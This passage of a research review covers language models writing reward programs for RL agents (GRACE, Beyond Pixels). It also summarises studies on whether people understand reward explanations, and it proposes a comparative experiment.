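*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the entire reward program. The model receives demonstrations and examples of random behaviour, and writes several reward functions in Python. The system scores each function by how well it gives high values to the expert's states and low values to the others. It then gives the model the code of a good candidate, along with states that the candidate scored wrongly, and prompts it for an improved version. It repeats this with the best programs. The system can also train an agent on the current reward and use the agent's trajectories as new examples of what not to reward.

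With eight demonstrations per task, the programs perfectly separated expert states from others in 20 grid-world tasks, including on held-out data. Agents trained on these rewards usually did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. When a single reward covered many tasks, agents trained on it succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the true reward and 31% for GAIL, an adversarial imitation method that had 2,000 demonstrations per task.

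A program that separated the recorded states perfectly could still be a poor reward for training. In a task where the agent had to open a matching door, it succeeded 35% of the time when trained on the learned program and 79% when trained on the true reward. In a task with two doors, agents trained on an early version of the program got stuck until the language model added intermediate rewards.

Code also suits some tasks better than others. On a simulated humanoid robot, GRACE's rewards led to average returns of 5,809 and 5,921 with two language models, while GAIL reached 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about the long lists of numbers that describe such a robot.

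GRACE does not start from a hand-designed reward. An engineer could add one to the first set of programs, and comparing it line by line with the final program would show the correction. But the score has no term for staying close to the engineer's version, so the search could rewrite all of it.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues instead have a language model write the logic of their shaping program and a numerical search set its thresholds and weights. The program is readable, but its input comes from neural networks that find objects in camera images and track points on them. If the tracker confuses the box with the table, the program can return a wrong value even if every line is correct.

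### Do people understand these rewards?

Zhou and Li, and Sapora and colleagues, both present readability as an advantage of their reward formats, but their experiments measure how well agents perform, not whether people understand the rewards. The evidence on people's understanding comes from other work.

The most direct evidence comes from *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), which compared many ways of explaining a reward. When a reward had more features, people understood it less well and found it more work. Showing people the reward directly was effective for both simple and complex rewards, which supports keeping rewards readable, but showing all or nearly all of the information increased the workload. Abstractions, which summarise the reward, were the next most effective and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. Sanneman,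 Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat this as a general trade-off between how much people understand and how hard they have to work.

A list of changed weights is a kind of summary, so it may also reduce the workload. But it leaves out information people need to predict the robot's behaviour. Someone who knows only that the gravel penalty fell by 0.18 cannot tell whether the robot will take the gravel path, because that also depends on the penalty for distance.

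*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested 124 people on how well they understood an agent in a simple strategy game. Some saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected, some saw which parts of the screen influenced it, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither.

Understanding a reward could also help people correct it. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people teach an agent more efficiently if they can see what it doesn't know about the reward. The robot-arm study by Merker and colleagues supports part of this, since people gave more useful demonstrations when the robot named the neglected feature. The researchers had already told everyone about all four goals, so naming the feature only directed their attention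 to it.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies a similar idea to preference comparisons. Participants answer ten questions for each of two tasks, and the study measures the quality of the learned reward and whether participants feel they understand what the questions are for. Someone could understand why a robot asks about a laptop without knowing how the learned reward weighs the laptop against a spilled cup.

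None of these studies compared showing people a hand-designed reward plus a correction with showing them the same learned reward as a single list. A direct test could show each version to a different group and ask both groups to predict the robot's route in new situations. The correction should reverse the engineer's choice in some of those situations, because a familiar prior is most likely to mislead people there.
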